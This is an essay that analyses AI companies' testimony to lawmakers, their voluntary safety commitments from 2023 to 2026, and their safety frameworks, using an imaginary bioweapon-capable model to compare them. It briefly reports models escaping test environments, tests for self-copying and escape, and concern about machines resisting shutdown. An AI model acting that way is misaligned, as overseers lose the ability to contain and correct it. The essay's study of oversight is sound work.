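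On 12 June, Sunak announced that the three companies would give British researchers "early or priority access" to their models. The technology site Tech Monitor asked each company how this would work. Morrison reports in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* that only Anthropic replied, offering general support but no details. Sunak had obtained the promise in less than three weeks, but he had not settled when access would begin or what researchers could do with it.

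### What Altman and Amodei told the Senate

A hearing leaves a much better record than a private meeting. Witnesses before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee testify under oath, opponents can answer them, and anyone can read the transcript.

At Altman's hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted an earlier remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind and asked what his biggest nightmare was, and Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor sitting beside him, then pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear. Altman replied that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, although he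 signed the statement about it two weeks later.

When Senator John Kennedy asked Altman what rules he would make, Altman proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences, tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the amount of computation used in training would be the easiest basis for deciding which models needed a licence, but that he preferred a threshold based on abilities, such as helping to create a new biological agent.

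Kennedy then asked whether Altman was qualified to administer these rules. Altman said, "I love my current job," and offered to recommend people who could do it. The exchange got a laugh, but the offer was odd because the new agency would license his company.

The other company witness, IBM's Christina Montgomery, disagreed with Altman. She wanted existing regulators to control risky uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, supported both an agency and licensing. Support for Altman's main proposal therefore did not depend simply on whether a witness worked in industry.

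Amodei gave the same subcommittee a narrower and more testable warning on 25 July, four days after the White House commitments. According to a companion volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help people misuse biology. Making a biological weapon requires some specialised knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google. Anthropic found that the AI tools of 2023 could supply some of it, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that in two to three years there would be a substantial risk of AI supplying all the missing pieces, which would let many more people carry out large-scale attacks.

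Amodei said that Anthropic had briefed several government officials, all of whom found the results disquieting. His opening statement gave no test scores, perhaps because the details could have helped an attacker, so senators had to rely heavily on his judgement. His forecast has held up fairly well, given that several developers added safeguards against this danger in 2025, though those safeguards do not show that a model can supply every missing piece.

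He asked Congress to secure the supply of AI chips and the models themselves, require new models to pass safety tests before release, and pay for research into better tests. Government security experts and other outsiders would conduct some of the tests. He warned that without reliable ways to measure danger, regulation would become "a rubber stamp".

Amodei was less forthcoming about his own company's finances. When Senator Josh Hawley asked how much of Anthropic belonged to Google, Amodei guessed "low double digits" and agreed that a press report of a $300 million investment for at least 10% was broadly correct. Hawley also asked about plans to put Anthropic's model into Google Search. Amodei said this was not happening at the time but that he could not speak about the future. Executives who testify as experts also have investors and commercial secrets to protect.

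The testimony seems to have affected how Blumenthal talked about risk. In May he called job losses his biggest nightmare, but in July he opened with pandemic viruses and machines that resist being switched off, and said the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced such fears. Executives were only partly responsible for this change, since the other two witnesses in July were academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and both gave broader warnings about loss of control than Amodei did in his opening remarks.

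On 8 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation that would create a licensing system and an independent oversight body, according to Inside Privacy (2023). CSET summarised its other aims as legal accountability for harm, national security, transparency, and protection of consumers and children. At a hearing on the proposal, Microsoft's Brad Smith, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog agreed that it was a good start, according to the law firm Kramer Levin. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year. Congress had not created a licensing system by the end of 2024.

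### The Senate's closed forums

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a technology moving this fast. In the autumn of 2023, he and three colleagues held nine "Insight Forums". Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists "guarding against doomsday scenarios" among the topics he promised to cover. Many participants published written statements, but Axios (2023) described the sessions as closed-door, so the public could not see how senators questioned them.

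The first forum, on 13 September, included Altman, Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO union federation, also took part, as did several civil rights advocates and researchers, so Fortune (2023) was wrong to report that only powerful technology executives had been invited. But the executives drew the most attention, and critics had good reason to object to senators hearing from them in private.

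The eighth forum, on 6 December, dealt directly with catastrophe. According to *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023), the first hour covered long-term risks and the second covered solutions. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Schumer) lists a fairly mixed group of speakers, including Bengio, the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande and Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

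Participants in the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum disagreed about whether AI was likely to cause a catastrophe. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies this danger. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, called the fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". Ng is a computer scientist who also invests in AI companies, so he too had a commercial interest, in his case in less regulation.

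Schumer told reporters that the panellists had been calmer than many of the experts who warned about AI in public, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. He concluded in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) that AI posed "both immediate and long-term risks" if left unchecked, a view almost everyone present could accept. The forums led in May 2024 to the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, which left the writing of bills to the Senate's committees. The roadmap's sponsors also held the first classified briefing on AI for all senators.

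### Bletchley and the advisory board

Britain made more progress with a more specific request. At Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, governments asked the companies to cooperate with official testing of new models before and after release. The companies agreed, according to the UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Sunak said that AI companies should not "mark their own homework, as many of them agree". Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that voluntary commitments would mean little without more accountability.

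Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute the same day and asked it to study dangers ranging from bias to the loss of human control, which his government described as extreme but most unlikely. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* includes supportive statements from Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and several other executives. Amodei said that managing AI's risks depended on governments' ability to measure what models can do. None of the executives named a model that the institute could test or a start date for testing, and the institute still lacked most of the promised access the following April.

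Still, the Bletchley summit made the government less dependent on what executives chose to tell it. The institute could hire its own scientists, and the summit commissioned Bengio to lead an international review of the evidence. Bengio and the institute's scientists could question executives' claims in a way that Sunak could not have done in a Downing Street meeting.

The American government instead gave executives an official role. On 26 April 2024, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced the 22 members of an AI Safety and Security Board, which Biden's executive order had called for. They included Altman, Amodei, Nadella, Pichai and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, along with airline and oil executives, academics, elected officials and civil rights leaders. Mayorkas asked them how to use AI safely in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport, and how to protect that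 infrastructure from attacks that use AI. The board's remit covered some catastrophic risks but left out most questions about loss of control.

In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework that it had developed with the board. The framework recommended that AI developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and that infrastructure operators keep people involved in important decisions. The heads of AI companies had therefore helped to write official advice for their own companies. The board had little time to do more, because the Trump administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

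### From asking for rules to judging a bill

An executive risks little by asking for regulation while no bill exists. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, was a better test of executives' support. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, its developer would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

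OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener dated 21 August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate the security risks of frontier AI, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision. Kwon's position was compatible with Altman's testimony, since Altman had asked for a federal agency rather than state ones. But Congress was not close to creating that agency, so in practice OpenAI was opposing a state bill when there was no federal alternative. Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, while Musk, who runs xAI, supported it.

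In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and limited the state's power to punish companies before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted many of the changes. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. A year earlier, Amodei had told the Senate that models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by government experts, yet his company had now helped to weaken enforcement before harm occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the law should punish bad outcomes and let companies experiment with ways to avoid them. This argument is reasonable for many products but weaker for catastrophes, because the penalty would come too late.

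Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

The two companies' positions then diverged further. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Two months later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 proposal for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for models. He had already named competition with China as a danger of regulation when he favoured licensing, which weakens any reply from OpenAI that this competition has since become much tougher.

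In June 2025, Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and in September it endorsed SB 53, California's successor to the vetoed bill. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements.

By then both sides were spending money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on frontier AI safety. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. When officials now hear from either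 company about risk, the company or its president has also funded a group that may campaign for or against them.

### Did the companies write the agenda?

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Hawley told Altman that this usually happened to federal agencies, and Blumenthal made the same point in July. Marcus said that capture in AI might mean government rules that look impressive and change little, but cost so much to follow that only the big companies can comply.

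Blumenthal worried more about a lack of expertise than about corruption. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but that the companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientists. Russell told the subcommittee that roughly $10 billion a month was going into start-ups working on artificial general intelligence. By his estimate, that was about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which covers most of American science.

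Altman's proposals offer some evidence against the charge. GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies that could train the largest models, including OpenAI. He told senators that rules should leave room for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects. A high enough licensing threshold would spare them at first, but an ambitious start-up would eventually cross it and face a process that its older rivals had helped to design.

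When Senator Cory Booker asked about the concentration of power in a few companies, Altman said it had both benefits and dangers. One benefit, he said, was that the government would have fewer companies to watch. He may well be right, but the view is also convenient for him, since OpenAI is one of those companies.

Congress never created licences, so if the leading companies wanted them to keep rivals out, they failed. OpenAI's later opposition to prior approval suggests that it did not see licensing as a lasting commercial advantage. A less flattering explanation is that Altman could safely ask for a strict system in 2023 because Congress was unlikely to pass one. The public record does not establish his motives, but it does show that the companies had early access to presidents, prime ministers and senators, and that the main results by the end of 2024 were voluntary promises.

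The companies' defenders reply that officials had to consult executives because nobody else had the knowledge. This is partly true. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, which no outside professor could have known. Marcus said he could not assess GPT-4's political biases because OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, though he guessed that Altman knew what was in it.

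Executives' knowledge of what their models can do does not make them the best judges of who should regulate those models, and they were not the only people with inside knowledge. In September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Margaret Mitchell, a former Google AI researcher (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). They could describe how the companies worked without having to defend them, although they no longer had access to the newest models.

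## What the companies promised governments, clause by clause

The written promises from these meetings are short, and what an official can ask for may depend on the wording of one clause. Companies signed three of them: the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and the 2026 accord. The G7 code of conduct of October 2023 covers similar ground, but governments wrote it and companies did not have to sign it.

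### The White House, July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises. There are eight, which DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, a law firm's summary, groups under safety, security and trust. The companies promised to:

1. attack their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), with help from outsiders, looking for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers such as biological and cyber threats;
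2. work to share information about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks;
6. report publicly on what each significant new model can do, where it falls short and which uses suit it;
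7. give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Nobody could tell when a company had broken the last of these promises. The promises useful to an official worried about catastrophe are those on red-teaming, information sharing, model weights and public reports.

The promise on weights is the most concrete. Companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", to give access only to people whose jobs require it, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. An inspector could check all of this. But the insider programme only has to match the protection a company gives its other valuable secrets. That protection could be weak at a developer like the ones Gladstone's informants described, where staff joked about the company's poor security.

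The public reports have to cover a company's safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. For dangerous capabilities, a company can leave out whatever it would be irresponsible to publish. This exception is sensible because a detailed account of how a model helps with a virus might itself help an attacker. A company would naturally share the withheld results with the government in a private briefing, which comes under the promise on information sharing. But the companies said only that they "will work to enhance" sharing, by setting up a mechanism for developing common standards. That is some of the weakest wording in the document, and it covers the information a government most needs.

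### Which models the White House promises left out

Where one of the eight promises mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". DWT lists the releases this wording excluded, which were among the companies' leading products: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The commitments therefore did not require Anthropic to publish a report on Claude 2, which it had released ten days before making them, or OpenAI to red-team GPT-4 again.

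The wording also excluded some future models, such as one released in 2024 that was slightly weaker than GPT-4. Because it compared models "overall," it could also exclude a model that was worse than GPT-4 at most tasks but better at designing a pathogen.

How much this matters today depends on what "current" means. If it refers to the frontier of July 2023, almost every serious model of 2026 is far beyond it, so the promises cover nearly all of them. If the frontier moves as companies release better models, the promises cover only a model that beats all its rivals, so a company in second place can ignore them. The first reading seems more natural to me for a document that names specific models, but a company's lawyers could defend either.

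Eight more companies joined in September 2023. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, and describes many of their promises as similar to the earlier ones. Apple brought the total to 16 in July 2024. Most of the newcomers were not trying to build the most powerful general-purpose model. Nvidia was best known for making chips, and Scale AI for preparing training data. The number of companies likely to produce a model above the frontier therefore grew much less than the number of signatories, which more than doubled.

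The companies meant the promises to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect. California's SB 53 covers only some of those issues, so a company would struggle to argue that the law has released it from the rest.

The announcement contained no means of enforcement, but DWT points to a possible one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has treated some broken public promises as deceptive. Some of the eight promises would be easier to enforce this way than others. The FTC could show that a company had released a major model without a report, but it would have a much harder time proving that a company had failed to "work to enhance" something.

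### From the G7 code to Seoul

The G7 governments published the Hiroshima code of conduct on 30 October 2023. It recommends that any organisation developing advanced AI take eleven actions, including testing for risks, reporting publicly on capabilities and investing in security. Since the code is guidance from governments, a company that ignores it has not necessarily broken a promise. In its announcement of the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government still counted the code among the "existing commitments" that the Seoul text built on.

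Nine of the 16 original Seoul signatories had already made the White House promises: the first seven companies, plus Cohere and IBM. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and xAI from the United States. Four more companies joined later. AGORA's copy of the text has only the original 16 because it dates from September 2024, before the British government added new names to its official list on 7 February 2025.

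The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of "current best practices", which are the eight White House promises, shortened and in the same order. Zhipu.ai and xAI therefore accepted those promises in outline without having joined the White House commitments. The list leaves out most of the detail, such as who should have access to weights.

The Seoul text also covers slightly more models. It defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, whereas the White House promises covered only models more powerful than those. A company that catches up with the leader is covered under the Seoul text, but one that remains well behind could argue that it has no frontier model and nothing to report.

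### Assessing risk and setting thresholds

The Seoul commitments set out three intended outcomes in eight numbered paragraphs. Five paragraphs cover the first outcome, which is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their models.

Companies promise to assess a model's risks before they deploy it, but to do so before and during training only "as appropriate". This qualification is significant because a model can be dangerous before its release if it is stolen or used internally. The assessment should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well its safeguards work and, again "as appropriate", the results of outside evaluations.

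Each company then sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduces it. For example, a developer might decide not to tolerate a model that can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. The company has to explain how it chose each threshold, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models are to the threshold. It can define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to tell when a model has crossed it.

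Governments have a modest role in setting thresholds, which "should be defined with input from trusted actors", including a company's home government "as appropriate". The government has no veto, and the company can decide that its input is not appropriate. The home government is that of the country where the company is headquartered, so the US government would advise OpenAI and the Chinese government would advise Zhipu.ai.

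Each company agreed to set its own limits, so two companies can set different limits for the same danger. In the UK government's announcement, Beth Barnes, the head of METR, said that international agreement on "red lines" was vital and welcomed the companies' agreement to set them out. Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese centre on long-term AI, said that thresholds needed to be interoperable. The companies also emphasised different dangers. Aidan Gomez of Cohere listed the most pressing concerns as disinformation, data security, bias and keeping people involved, none of which is obviously a catastrophic risk.

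### The promise not to develop or deploy

The strongest clause in the Seoul text commits companies, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

In practice, a company would test its model, compare the result with its threshold, add safeguards and then judge the remaining risk. If that risk is still too high, the company has to stop developing the model as well as withhold it from sale, since withholding it would not remove the risks that arise before release.

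Under these commitments, the company makes every judgement itself. It picks the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. It can also change its approach if it publicly explains the change and its reasons, so a developer whose new model crosses the threshold could raise the threshold without breaking the commitments.

A decent argument for this flexibility is that nobody knew in May 2024 where the right thresholds lay, and a company that could never correct a bad one might have set it too loosely from the start. Anna Makanju of OpenAI praised the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science". But a company will feel the most pressure to revise a threshold when it is about to cost the company money. Publicity is the only check on this, and it works only if outsiders can tell whether a revision was made for scientific or commercial reasons.

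The promise is also harder to apply to open-weight models, because a company cannot recall them if they prove more dangerous than expected. Nearly all the protection has to come from the assessment before release. Both Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute mentioned their open-source models in statements welcoming the commitments.

Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, described the commitments as helping to lay a foundation for domestic regulation.

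### What Seoul signatories have to disclose

The second outcome, accountability, has a single paragraph, which gives no role to anyone outside the companies. The companies promise to create internal governance for these commitments, assign people to the work and give them enough resources.

The third outcome, transparency, matters most for government risk assessment. Companies have to report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, unless publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. They "should still" share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". This is clearer than the White House promise to work on information sharing because it covers the material a company withholds from the public, although the company still decides what is appropriate.

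Companies must also explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models, judging their safety frameworks and checking that the companies follow those frameworks. The words "if at all" allow a company to keep this promise by announcing that no outsider tests its models. The announcement would still tell an official that nobody outside the company had checked its results, but it would not give her access to the model.

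Testing by foreign governments has even weaker support in the text, which refers to evaluations by home governments and by "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". For an American developer, UK AISI is one of those other bodies, even though Britain helped organise the commitments. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American companies not to give UK AISI new models before release, and a company could comply without breaking this clause.

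Under the text's one firm deadline, companies had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. They had almost nine months to do so, and anyone could easily check who had missed the deadline.

### The accord of September 2026

Companies largely wrote the 2026 accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the executives met President Trump for lunch on 29 September. Politico's sources said that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and administration officials also helped shape it.

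The companies had reason to hurry. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month in which about 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

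Trump signed alongside Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Huang, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both earlier sets of commitments, did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Only Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were original signatories of all three texts.

The accord fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. Each company promises four "layers" of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

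- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems.
- **An internal checking team.** Its members make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
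- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This organisation independently assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the control teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord improves on the Seoul commitments in some ways. Its controls apply during training without the qualifier "as appropriate", and a company cannot comply by explaining that it has no outside auditor. Directors will find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident if the auditor's warning went to their committee. Such a system might have helped with the internal safety warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed.

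However, an auditor who asks only whether controls operate as intended can approve a weak system that works as designed. None of the four layers includes a threshold at which a company must stop, so the auditor has no limit to check the model against. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually include such a limit.

It is also unclear who would qualify as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors and called the problem a giant loophole. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation. Her question is still a good one, because a developer that can choose any evaluator has an incentive to choose a lenient one.

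A government gets little from the four layers, because the reports go to the company's board and no layer requires the company to publish them or send them to officials. On this point the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which at least provide for sharing sensitive details with a home government.

### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name someone to oversee the accord, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

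Trump's case for self-policing was partly practical. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he said it was very hard for someone to come in and "get into these models" because they were so complex. This is true, but the accord's third layer requires an outside auditor to do something close to that. If a private auditor can learn enough to assess a developer's controls, a government inspector with the same access and expertise could too.

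Amodei signed but stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu. Zuckerberg also called it "a start" outside the White House and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. They may have had different next steps in mind, since Amodei had called for slower AI development and Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from such calls. Amodei had also said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, sounded more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

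The accord states that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought this was far too little. He argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in how developers compete would reduce the risks.

The signed text had no deadline, but the companies have since accepted some dates. Officials from the administration's AI task force met the six signatories, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state outlet's report citing the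 White House, gives 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum oversight standards. Officials can now see whether a company is late, but the accord provides no penalty for lateness.

### The three texts compared

| | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 at first, later 20 | 6 |
| Scope | Generative models stronger overall than the "current" frontier | Models that match or exceed the most advanced | Frontier models, in training and deployment |
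| Trigger | A significant new release, for public reports | Risk that reaches the company's own threshold | None; the controls run continuously |
| Strength of the verb | "Will" for reports and security; "will work to" for information sharing | "Commit not to" for the extreme case; "should" and "as appropriate" for governments' role | "Implement", "empower" and "partner with" |
| Who checks | Outsiders help test models, but nobody checks compliance | The company, which explains whether outsiders take part | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
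| What happens on breach | Criticism, and possibly FTC action | Criticism | Criticism; "morally binding", with no penalty |

The differences are easier to see with Larch, the imaginary model that can help a novice make a dangerous virus. Suppose its developer has signed all three texts.

Under the White House commitments, the company has to red-team Larch for biological dangers and publish a report when it releases the model. It can leave out the virus results on the grounds that publishing them would be irresponsible. It should then work towards sharing them privately, but there is no deadline.

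Under the Seoul commitments, a company can define its threshold by what a model can do or by the overall risk of an attack, and the outcome depends on which it chose. If the threshold refers to what a model can do, Larch has probably crossed it, and the company must add effective safeguards or stop. If it refers to overall risk, the company's leaders can take into account the existing checks on buyers of biological materials and conclude that the risk is tolerable.

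Under the accord, the auditor would check whether the company's biological monitoring works, which it does, since the company's own biologists found the problem. The auditor could therefore give the controls a clean report, and the board committee could confirm that the right people had received the warning, but the leaders would still be free to release Larch.

The official who has heard a rumour about Larch would do best to cite the Seoul paragraph on sharing details with home governments. If the company replies that sharing would not be appropriate, none of the three texts lets her overrule it.

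## Company safety frameworks and their thresholds

A company uses its safety framework to set the thresholds it promised at Seoul and to explain what it will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different terms for what is broadly the same procedure:

1. The company names a danger, such as a novice using its model to make a pandemic virus.
2. It sets a threshold, meaning the amount of help from a model that would make this danger serious.
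3. It tests the model. Quick tests ask about laboratory methods, while slow and expensive ones check whether people do better at laboratory work with the model than without it.
4. If the model has reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards. Some stop customers from getting dangerous answers, and others stop thieves from taking the weights.
5. Senior staff decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

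Companies test their models at intervals, so they need to leave a margin for progress between tests. In 2024 Anthropic planned a full assessment after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better algorithms) or after every six months of other improvements. A model that improved unusually fast could still cross a threshold between assessments.

### Larch at the end of 2024

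Suppose that Larch, the imaginary model that can help a novice make a dangerous virus, had been ready in December 2024.

Anthropic's threshold at the time was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological weapon. Larch can help people with no training, so it would almost certainly have met that threshold. Anthropic also required itself to make a positive case that a model was still far enough below the threshold, and the biologists' findings about Larch would have ruled that out.

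Anthropic would then have needed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, one of its numbered sets of protections. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the directors, but did not need the approval of either. If the safeguards were inadequate, the company had to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a slightly later version, calls this a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic had also promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, so a US official might have heard about Larch from the company, though perhaps not in much detail.

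OpenAI (2023) graded the risk of models from low to critical in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework. A model's biological risk was high if it enabled someone with basic training in the field to create a threat, and critical if it enabled anyone to create a known threat. Larch helps untrained people with much of the work but perhaps not all of it, so OpenAI's staff could have argued for either grade. They would then have graded Larch again with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if this second grade was medium or lower, and had to stop developing a model if it was still critical.

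At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff made a recommendation, the company's leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI's board therefore had a clearer power to overrule than Anthropic's board had under Anthropic's policy. But OpenAI did not promise to notify a government, so an official might have had to wait for the published test results.

Google DeepMind (2024) called its thresholds critical capability levels. One covered models that significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats, so Larch would probably have set off the company's early-warning tests. Staff would then have written a response plan, which could have paused the release. However, Google DeepMind was only aiming to have the whole process working by early 2025, and it had not named the people who would approve such a plan. It was also still exploring when to alert outside bodies.

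### Larch under the current versions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, keeps the 2024 threshold for biological weapons almost word for word. A higher threshold covers models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Larch reaches only the lower threshold, because it helps novices make an existing weapon.

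For models at the lower threshold, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its competitors do. These protections include classifiers, which are separate models that screen questions and answers, and payments to outsiders who find ways around them. Under this policy, Larch's developer could not drop the classifiers just because its leaders trusted the existing checks on buyers of biological materials.

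In February 2026 Anthropic set a public but non-binding goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

But officials can be less sure of hearing about Larch in advance than they could in 2024, because the current policy no longer includes the promise to notify the US government. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also promises to report on certain models used only by its own staff, within 30 days of finding that they pose much greater risks than earlier ones. However, this promise covers only risks from misalignment or automated research, and Larch's danger is biological.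 The policy therefore would not require Anthropic to tell a government about Larch during the two months before its release. The law might, but Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach thirteen months later. Larch would rate as high under the framework because it can help a novice create a known biological threat. The framework allows OpenAI to release a high-risk model if it has taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model rated above medium.

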